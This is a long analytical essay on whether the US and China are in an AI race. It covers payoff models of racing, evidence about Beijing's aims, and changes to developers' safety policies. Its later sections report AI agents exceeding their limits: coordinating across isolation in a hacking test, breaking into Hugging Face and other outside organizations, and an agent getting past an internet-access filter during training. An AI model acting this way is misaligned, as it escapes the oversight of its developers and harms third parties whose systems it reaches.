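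Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, joint restraint 3, a race between both sides 2, and holding back alone 0. They argue that a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit, and lower its value from 2 to 1. This change alone doesn't remove the incentive to race, because racing alone is still worth more than joint restraint. They then argue that winning is worth less than people think, since a rival could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centers, and lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as joint restraint.

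That makes racing alone and joint restraint equally good, which isn't enough to make restraint wise. A country should still race if holding back gains it nothing when its rival also holds back, and leaves it much worse off when its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, which would strengthen the case against racing. Their argument depends on that point more than their table suggests.

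The researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, don't assume either game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive a condition for telling which one two countries are in. Each country either develops AI at a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting risk. The first to reach AGI gets a benefit A, and the second gets a smaller benefit B. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance x of coming first, where x is less than half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

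(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival doesn't. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and the slower country has a one-in-four chance of winning. Then the left side is 0.25 × 8, or 2. If each country loses less than 2 from the extra danger, both will accelerate. If each loses more than 2, each would rather keep to the baseline as long as the other does.

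Even then, a race remains possible. In this model the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country adds no danger by accelerating after its rival has. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. If two reckless projects are more dangerous than one, a country has more reason to hold back, even after its rival has accelerated.

They also study a version in which AGI might arrive in any round and the countries earn money from ordinary AI until it does. Restraint is easier to sustain here, because each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. The threat works best when AGI seems far away and careful development pays well in the meantime. It would work less well once both countries thought AGI was close, since they would have fewer years of cooperation left to lose.

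### How belief about the danger changes the game

A made-up example shows how much depends on what leaders believe. Suppose a country values winning at 10, its rival winning at −10, joint restraint at 6, and loss of control at −30. If one side races alone, it wins unless it loses control, which happens with probability p. If both race, the probability of losing control doubles to 2p, and otherwise each has an even chance of winning. At p = 2 percent, racing alone is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 30, or 9.2.

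| Your country | Its rival | p = 2% | p = 20% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Races | Restrains | 9.2 | 2 | −2 |
| Restrains | Races | −10.4 | −14 | −16 |
| Races | Races | −1.2 | −12 | −18 |

At 2 percent, your country should race whatever its rival does, since 9.2 beats 6 and −1.2 beats −10.4. The rival reasons the same way, so both end up with −1.2 when they could have had 6. At 20 percent, your country prefers restraint if its rival restrains, because 6 beats 2, but it still prefers to race if its rival does. Racing alone beats joint restraint only while p is below (10 − 6)/(10 + 30), or 10 percent. Above 25 percent, your country should hold back even if its rival races, because joining in would double an already high risk.

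Trust matters most just above the 10 percent line. At 20 percent, your country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. At 12 percent, it would need to be about 87 percent sure.

The level of risk at which restraint becomes attractive also depends on how bad a leader thinks loss of control would be. If the leader values it at −100 instead of −30, restraint becomes attractive at a risk of less than 4 percent. If the leader sees it as an industrial accident and values it at only −5, racing alone looks better until the risk reaches about 27 percent. Two leaders given the same estimate of the risk could therefore make opposite choices.

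Now suppose Washington puts the danger at 2 percent and Beijing puts it at 20. Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer that both hold back, but it knows Washington won't. By its own estimate, it gets −12 from racing and −14 from holding back, so it races too. One government that underestimates the risk can start a race that the other fears, so it may not be enough for leaders on only one side to understand the danger.

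Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, find something similar in a more elaborate model. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be for each side to pause. The temptation to race is greatest when the two countries are nearly level. When one is well ahead, at some levels of severity the leader pauses out of fear while the country behind races on, hoping to overtake it. An American pause might therefore not persuade China to stop. If both sides think a catastrophe would be bad enough, though, both pause out of self-interest. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise concludes that dangers which build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

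Roussel and colleagues are not neutral, since two of the seven belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Their 15 percent comes from surveys of researchers' opinions, so it isn't a direct measure of the danger. That figure doesn't affect how the game changes as fear rises, but any claim about which game the United States and China are playing now depends on it.

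### What if control is easy, or the rival won't stop?

Supporters of racing can reply that the danger is small. If developers can control very capable systems without much trouble, p is low and the table favors racing. Game theory can't refute the claim that the danger is small. Some evidence suggests that experts are worried. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But an AI system could seek power and fail to get it, so this isn't an estimate of loss of control.

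Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that even perfectly controlled AI could be dangerous. Its owners could misuse it, a frightened rival could start a war, or people could gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they no longer ran their own societies. Preventing these things would take laws, treaties and public debate, which move slowly however fast the technology improves. This is a good reason not to hurry, but it doesn't show how large the risks are, and someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe might accept all of them.

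A better objection is that competition may help safety research. Researchers learn more about controlling advanced AI when they have advanced AI to study, and capable systems could do some of the research themselves. A developer that falls behind may also have less money to spend on safety. If that is right, slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that much safety research is useful only to a developer that can stop. A test might show that a new model deceives its operators, but that does little good if the company feels it must release the model anyway. They also point out that if a race makes AI improve twice as fast, researchers get half as long to study each generation. To do the same amount of work on each one, researchers would need about twice as many people or twice as much help from AI. A race might bring in enough money to pay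 for that, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect it to shift people and computing power toward making AI more capable instead. The outcome depends on how developers spend their money, and it can't be worked out from a payoff table.

The hardest objection is that a careless rival may keep racing anyway. Katzke and Futerman give an example. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which the United States considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about its own survival will take the 10 percent risk, even though doing so also risks everyone else's survival.

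But the 20 percent can change. If an agreement reduced it to 5 percent, the same government would choose to hold back. American racing could also raise it by convincing Beijing that the United States intends to dominate China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to do so, and that treating China as if it were could cause it to race. A ruling party determined to keep its power also has its own reason to refuse a system it couldn't control.

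The strength of this reply depends on China's intentions and everyone else's. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, and worry that the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for all. Few of those projects could afford to compete today, but as computing gets cheaper and methods improve, an agreement between two governments would cover less and less of the danger.

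A country can also make a careless rival less dangerous. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods for controlling AI, since no government wants its rival's system to escape. The United States did something like this in the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on surviving the arrival of AGI, however fast it comes, by building defenses against an adversary's AI. Both ideas are useful even if China never agrees to anything. But sharing helps only if someone has found a method that works and the rival is willing to spend time using it.

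### Stopping a rival by sabotage

In 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a harsher way to deal with a rival that won't stop. They argued that the great powers should deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to wreck any project that came close. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with covert sabotage, escalate to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers only as a last resort. If every government believed the threat, none would have much reason to race.

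The main doubt is whether anything short of bombing would work. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, a government-backed project would have strong security and could use its own AI systems to find and fix weaknesses. Even countries at war have rarely done severe, well-aimed damage by cyberattack. If sabotage failed, a state would have to threaten missile strikes on a nuclear-armed rival, perhaps because of a mistaken report about activity inside a data center. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject the idea outright, because a race could also lead to nuclear war and they can't tell which risk is greater. But they expect it only to delay superintelligence, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without giant data centers, which are easy targets.

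## The case that China is not racing to superintelligence

Most arguments for and against racing assume that both countries want superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, thinks this assumption is wrong about China. In his chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the claim that China is racing to superintelligence comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". He accepts that there is a race to AGI, but in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he describes it as a race among mostly American companies.

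Critics of the idea that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence make three claims, each of which needs different evidence. The first is that no such race exists. The second is that China is competing hard, but to get AI into everyday use across its economy. The third is that talk of a race could start one, which might be true even if China has no interest in superintelligence today.

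### How the story reached Washington

*When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, describes how technology companies spread the idea of a race with China. Lu tells much of the history in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, starting in 2017, when China's State Council set a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to a New Yorker report she cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that his claim was just a sales pitch.

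Other companies used the story for other purposes. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018, after a political consultancy had misused Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, and Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Both won large Pentagon contracts in the same period.

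Under President Biden, the story focused more on AGI. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The administration restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. After that, many people in Washington began to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to get it would dominate permanently. Senior Biden officials privately told Axios that they calculated every move to keep China from winning.

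Companies have also used the story of a race with China to argue against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, and used the rivalry to support every proposal it made, including looser copyright rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, finds the same argument in disputes over antitrust and data privacy.

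Politicians in both parties now take the race for granted. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 where Ted Cruz, a Republican, said America had to beat China, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Altman, who was testifying, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

But companies disagree on what the race requires. Anthropic supports tighter chip controls, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each company's idea of how to win fits its business or its beliefs about AGI.

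Some American companies have a reason to exaggerate the threat of a Chinese race to AGI, and would probably warn about one whether or not it existed, so their warnings are poor evidence that it does. The claim could still be true, and the 2017 plan that first alarmed Washington was China's own.

Some of the critics have long followed Chinese industry. Rendall and colleagues cite the consultant Paul Triolo, among other analysts, for the view that China isn't obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Triolo wrote *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race* (2025) with Alvin Wang Graylin, who used to run the electronics company HTC's business in China.

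### What Beijing wants from AI

China's AI+ plan, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not contain the words "AGI" or "superintelligence", according to Transformer. Chinese officials modeled the plan on Internet+, a 2015 campaign to get businesses online. They want AI to help the economy grow and to ease the problems of a changing population. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which were valuable mostly because so many people used them.

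Kyle Chan calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" in *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), a podcast from the American think tank Brookings. He means that Beijing takes AI very seriously and wants it in factories, schools, hospitals and government offices, but hasn't organized its policy around building a machine that can do everything people can.

The policy is harder to interpret in translation because the usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that can do many tasks instead of one. In 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, called for developing 通用人工智能. A few months later, an article in *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, explained the term by contrasting it with specialized AI, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*. In the view of High Capacity, a newsletter on Chinese technology, the term also means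 something closer to general-purpose AI in the few other official texts that use it.

China could have a secret program that its official documents don't mention. But a serious attempt at superintelligence would probably need huge amounts of computing power in a few places, which would be much harder to hide than a written plan. Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power.

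The ChinaTalk article, from April 2025, presents a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic, who doubts it. The Believer says China would build giant data centers if American export controls didn't keep it short of chips. The Skeptic replies that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024. In theory that was enough for several clusters of 100,000 chips, the size American companies were building. But China spread its chips across many small clusters and left many of them underused. When one ministry offered funding for "AGI", the projects it described were to have clusters of only 1,024 chips by 2025, about 1 percent of the American size. The same funding round covered the metaverse and humanoid robots.

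The Skeptic's point about chips is some of the best evidence that Beijing was not racing to AGI, because it helps separate what China wanted to do from what it could do. It isn't conclusive, because many of those chips were probably weaker than the American ones, and local governments may each have wanted their own data center. But a central government that thought AGI was urgent would have had good reason to overrule the local governments.

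### What the money shows

American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese companies do. Chan said in June 2026 that, by some estimates, American companies would spend a trillion dollars or more on data centers and computing in 2027. Alibaba, China's biggest AI spender, promised in early 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year. Amazon alone spent more than four times that in 2024. The Chinese developer Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, including the proceeds of its stock-market listing, while Microsoft has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

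These totals are weaker evidence about China's aims than they seem. Chinese developers have less money and fewer advanced chips, so they may be trying just as hard as their American competitors. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates remarks made at a Beijing conference that January by Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models. He said the United States may have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China. He added that American companies put a great deal of theirs into research on the next generation of models, while his team used most of its own just to meet its commitments.

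How China divides its money is more revealing. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced a trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year, to be spread across the whole industry, including robots, drones, biological manufacturing and new materials. ChinaTalk's Believer treats this as proof of commitment, but a government set on reaching superintelligence first would probably concentrate its money more.

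### What Chinese company heads want

The evidence looks different for companies. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, said his company was doing research related to superintelligence and aimed to lead the world.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in a speech in September 2025. AGI now seemed inevitable, he said, and would be only the beginning. In Afra, in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, a translation of the speech lays out three stages:

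1. AI learns from what people have written.
2. It acts for people by using tools and writing software.
3. It connects directly to data from the physical world, retrains itself and surpasses people.

Wu expects early forms of superintelligence to emerge from the third stage. He clearly means superintelligence in the strong sense, so the translation is not ambiguous here.

Afra calls this the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) cites an NBC News report that presented the speech as a challenge to the common view that China cares only about practical uses. ChinaTalk's introduction to Afra's article says Wu seemed sincere but that investors were a better explanation for the change in tone, since Alibaba's shares had risen on its growing cloud business and its plans to spend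 on AI. Earlier in 2025, Wu had also given a commercial reason for wanting AGI, saying that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so AGI would create the world's largest industry.

Yang gave a different reason at the January 2026 conference. Quoting a conversation with Kimi, his company's model, he said that abandoning AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilization, and that fear must not stop progress. However dangerous he thinks AGI is, he evidently doesn't see that as a reason to stop.

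Not every Chinese company head agrees with these aims, and those who use the same words may mean different things. According to ChinaTalk's 2025 account, Robin Li of Baidu said that AI was still far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. At the conference, Tang described "superintelligence" as perhaps exceeding people in certain areas, a much weaker notion than Wu's. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype, and suggests that anyone who asks whether China takes AGI seriously should first decide what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China.

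At least one of China's largest companies has said it wants to build superintelligence, and several of the country's best-known developers want AGI. So it is too strong to say that China has no interest in superintelligence, if "China" includes its companies. But these statements are little evidence of a national race, since the companies could all want AGI without the government having decided to try to build it first.

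### Signs of a change in Beijing

The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate also cites evidence about the government. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong announced their own AGI programs. In early 2025 Liang met Xi Jinping and the premier, Li Qiang. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in *People's Daily* that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and called AI a commanding height in great-power competition.

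The Skeptic answers most of this. The local programs emphasized ordinary uses such as health care and city management. Meetings with Xi are a way to show support for private business, and makers of phones, cars and other hardware got the best seats. ChinaTalk concluded that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about the government, but warned that the debate reflected the situation in early 2025. It said a radical concentration of resources, together with a change in public statements, could signal that China was starting to race.

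Since then, public statements have changed more than the use of resources. Wu gave his speech, and in March 2026 the government released its 15th Five-Year Plan, which says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this cautious wording as a sign that Beijing hasn't committed itself to any particular approach. That seems right, since officials who had settled on a crash program would be unlikely to describe it as exploring. Still, general AI is now in the country's main economic plan, and officials could later build on that sentence.

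Some analysts think the rivalry is already real. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. He thinks only money and physical limits hold either back. His account exposes a weakness in the argument that the race is really among American companies, because both races could be going on at once.

R. David Edelman, who advised President Obama on technology, also disagrees with part of Chan's account on the Brookings podcast. He thinks American politicians often use the race to justify policies after the fact, whereas in China racing is "more baked into the dynamic". But he doesn't think Beijing is racing to AGI. He says American companies are pursuing that goal, while the Chinese government is working with its companies to apply AI.

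### A different race may lead to the same place

Edelman expects the country that spreads AI through its economy to gain more than the one that builds the best model. His example is 5G mobile networks. The United States built them too, but its security officials despaired at having to rely on foreign equipment. He says some American companies privately admit that they use Chinese open-weight models because these cost 5 percent as much as American ones.

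The Trump administration has often described its own aims in similar terms. According to Transformer, the administration's AI adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks, then White House AI czar, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Rendall and colleagues add that the government has repeatedly loosened chip controls, which doesn't look like a consistent policy of racing to superintelligence. On this evidence, both governments have been competing mainly for customers, while the clearest race to superintelligence is among companies.

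China might build superintelligence even if it never races to be first, so the absence of a race is less reassuring than it sounds. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told the January conference that Chinese researchers prefer problems already shown to be solvable. He said that once they know something works, they expect to reproduce it within a few months or so. If an American company built superintelligence, Chinese companies would probably try to copy it, even though the AI+ plan left out superintelligence.

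If Yao is right, an American slowdown would also slow China down, at least for a while, because Chinese developers would have fewer proven methods to copy. This weakens the argument that the United States must hurry because China will build the same thing anyway. But China's reliance on copying may not last. Yao hoped China would break the habit, and Tang told the same conference that he wanted Zhipu to look for entirely new methods.

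### Could talk of a race start one?

Researchers have warned against describing AI development as a race for almost as long as people have described it that way. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh on the dangers of this narrative, and argues that it makes safety precautions and cooperation less likely even if there is no actual race. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold.

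There is some evidence that such talk weakens the people in China who want caution. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one of the meetings said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Talk of a race also makes cooperation harder for Americans. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists in 2026 and called for international rules on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

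One remark at a conference can't show that American talk has changed Chinese policy. The State Council published its 2017 plan before most of the American alarm that Lu describes, so the alarm didn't create China's ambition to lead in AI. If Chinese companies have picked up the idea of superintelligence from the United States, American companies may have spread it more by making it look profitable than by making it look threatening. Afra notes that Wu's speech borrowed heavily from Silicon Valley's optimism, and that Chinese founders study Silicon Valley closely.

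The critics' claims are also in some tension. They say that Americans have been talking about a race since 2017 and that Beijing still isn't racing to superintelligence, which suggests that talk alone does little to persuade Beijing to race. But such talk was easier to ignore when AI systems were weak. If American systems begin to improve themselves quickly, Chinese leaders may take it much more seriously.

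## What developers have done under competitive pressure

Companies are the clearest competitors in the race to build better AI, so their conduct is the best test of whether racing makes developers careless. Many experts expect it to. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, during which they could read each other's reasons and change their ratings. Competition tied for first in severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by late 2030.

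These scores are expert opinions, and the definition of the risk covered competition both between companies and between states. An expert worried only about OpenAI's rivalry with Google could have given the same score as one worried only about the rivalry between the United States and China.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's case is unusually well documented because the company wrote down in advance when it would pause development. In September 2023 it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards ready if a model became capable of, for example, helping someone make a biological weapon. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic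 ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

To comply with the policy, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It turned on these stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, so competition can also spread good practice.

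But a company that writes its own rules can also relax them. On May 14, 2025, the same month it activated the stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that went with them, so that it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the dangers in question mostly didn't depend on an employee stealing a model. That may be right, but Anthropic didn't need anyone outside the company to approve the change.

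On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the pledge to pause. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

1. It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was too little to show that they were dangerous and too much to show that they were safe.
2. The federal government had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and showed little interest in safety rules.
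3. No company could meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable governments' hackers was "currently not possible".

The first of these reasons is partly an effect of speed, though none of them is simply that a rival was catching up. A developer without rivals could wait for a long study to settle the question about biology. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial for this purpose, but found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

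Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave up the pledge because it expected to face this situation, though it acknowledged that the situation "has not yet arisen".

### What Anthropic promises now

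The new policy ties Anthropic's promises to delay a highly capable model to what its competitors are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and delay as needed |
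| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row is an inference from the other three, and it describes the case that critics of racing worry about most. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that might be dangerous, and a rival with weaker safeguards is two months behind. Anthropic has a competitor, and that competitor isn't careful, so neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies.

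The promise in the first row also becomes more likely to lapse the longer Anthropic keeps it, because every month of delay shortens the lead it depends on. The second promise requires strong evidence about every close competitor, so a single secretive company is enough to cancel it. If Chinese developers caught up while publishing little about their safety work, the second promise could stop applying even if those developers were being careful.

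In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. In the changelog of the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic describes that revision as mostly a clarification. The revision allows the company to pause when that would be right but doesn't require it to.

Critics thought the damage extended beyond Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. In Anthropic's defense, it could have kept the pledge in name by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, which it says would have undermined the point of the policy.

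In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress toward them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. That goal concerns misuse, while Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, deals more directly with human control. The report argues that severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful goals that show up throughout a model's behavior) is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also acknowledges that the models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

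Anthropic has also kept adjusting its danger thresholds. One is meant to identify when AI dramatically speeds up AI research. In February the company set it at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. It reasoned that a steady trend might well continue rather than accelerate. The change is defensible, but it means AI systems could do much of the research without crossing the threshold. The policy's separate threshold for systems in a position to commit sabotage covers some of that danger.

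The policy still has some effect. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic activated part of the policy in November, shortly before listing its shares.

### Which competitors mattered

The competitive pressure behind Anthropic's February rewrite of its safety pledge seems to have come mainly from American rivals. Anthropic's post explaining the change doesn't mention China. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", without saying which competitors. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and weak regulation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises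 AI safety pledge as competition heats up* lists OpenAI, xAI and Google as rivals.

The Indian Express also describes pressure from the American government. On the day Anthropic released the new policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use of its models. That dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the policy rewrite was under way before the ultimatum. Anthropic had set at least one of the goals that accompany the new policy by February 19.

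Pressure from investors is harder to rule out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom, and a company that needs to raise billions of dollars has reason to worry about a promise to stop. Competition with China could also have influenced companies without anyone mentioning it. Good evidence of that would be internal records showing that a company shortened a test because of a Chinese release, or a pattern of American companies loosening their rules after Chinese advances rather than after each other's.

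### When the developers' own agents got out

In 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, reached systems outside the companies testing them. The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, during a test of the hacking skills of OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its agents had probably been responsible.

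METR, a research group that tests AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

Anthropic had similar failures. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests going back to April. It said it had set up those tests incorrectly.

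These incidents are strong evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of their systems without noticing, but weaker evidence that competitive pressure caused them. METR's explanation concerns the agents' goals, and Anthropic's concerns a mistake in the setup. Hurrying makes such a mistake more likely, but it can happen without time pressure too, especially when a team is testing something new.

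Evidence of haste would have to come from inside the companies. It would need to show whether engineers warned that the tests weren't properly isolated, whether managers refused them time to check, and whether a release date played a part. If managers brought a release forward, doing so to beat Google would point to domestic competition, while doing so to beat DeepSeek would point to the race with China.

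### Work that the companies stopped

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its work. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Both pauses have ended. On September 3, six days after the large run restarted, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model.

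Anthropic announced on August 31 that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills. For several weeks, it also paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practice tasks.

OpenAI stopped more work in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and by September 25 it had said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. On September 28, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because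 the model didn't reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible for developers to stop. OpenAI held back valuable work while its rivals were free to continue, and no law is known to have required this. Still, most of the pauses followed failures that had already reached other people's computers. A company that stops after an accident may be less willing to stop over a worrying test result that no outsider would hear about. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in controlling AI could make companies and governments complacent, much as decades without a nuclear war have made people trust deterrence.

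OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of restraint, because the company found the problem in its own tests, before the public could use the model, and gave up a planned release. It also had a commercial reason, since another break-in after a summer of them would have been very embarrassing. The decision would be stronger evidence if OpenAI held to it while a rival released a better model.

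### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay in November 2026 is different, because the company says no incident prompted it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It wanted the time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. The plan included moving more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to working on safety.

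Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, and barred any newly trained model that advances the frontier from helping with research on its successors for 14 days, except for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were, but it suggests that the company had a large backlog of security work.

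Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China, but it would be nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. Google, meanwhile, had released four frontier models since mid-October. Anthropic's caution therefore set it back mainly against other American companies, and China would have become the more urgent worry only if the delay had gone on much longer.

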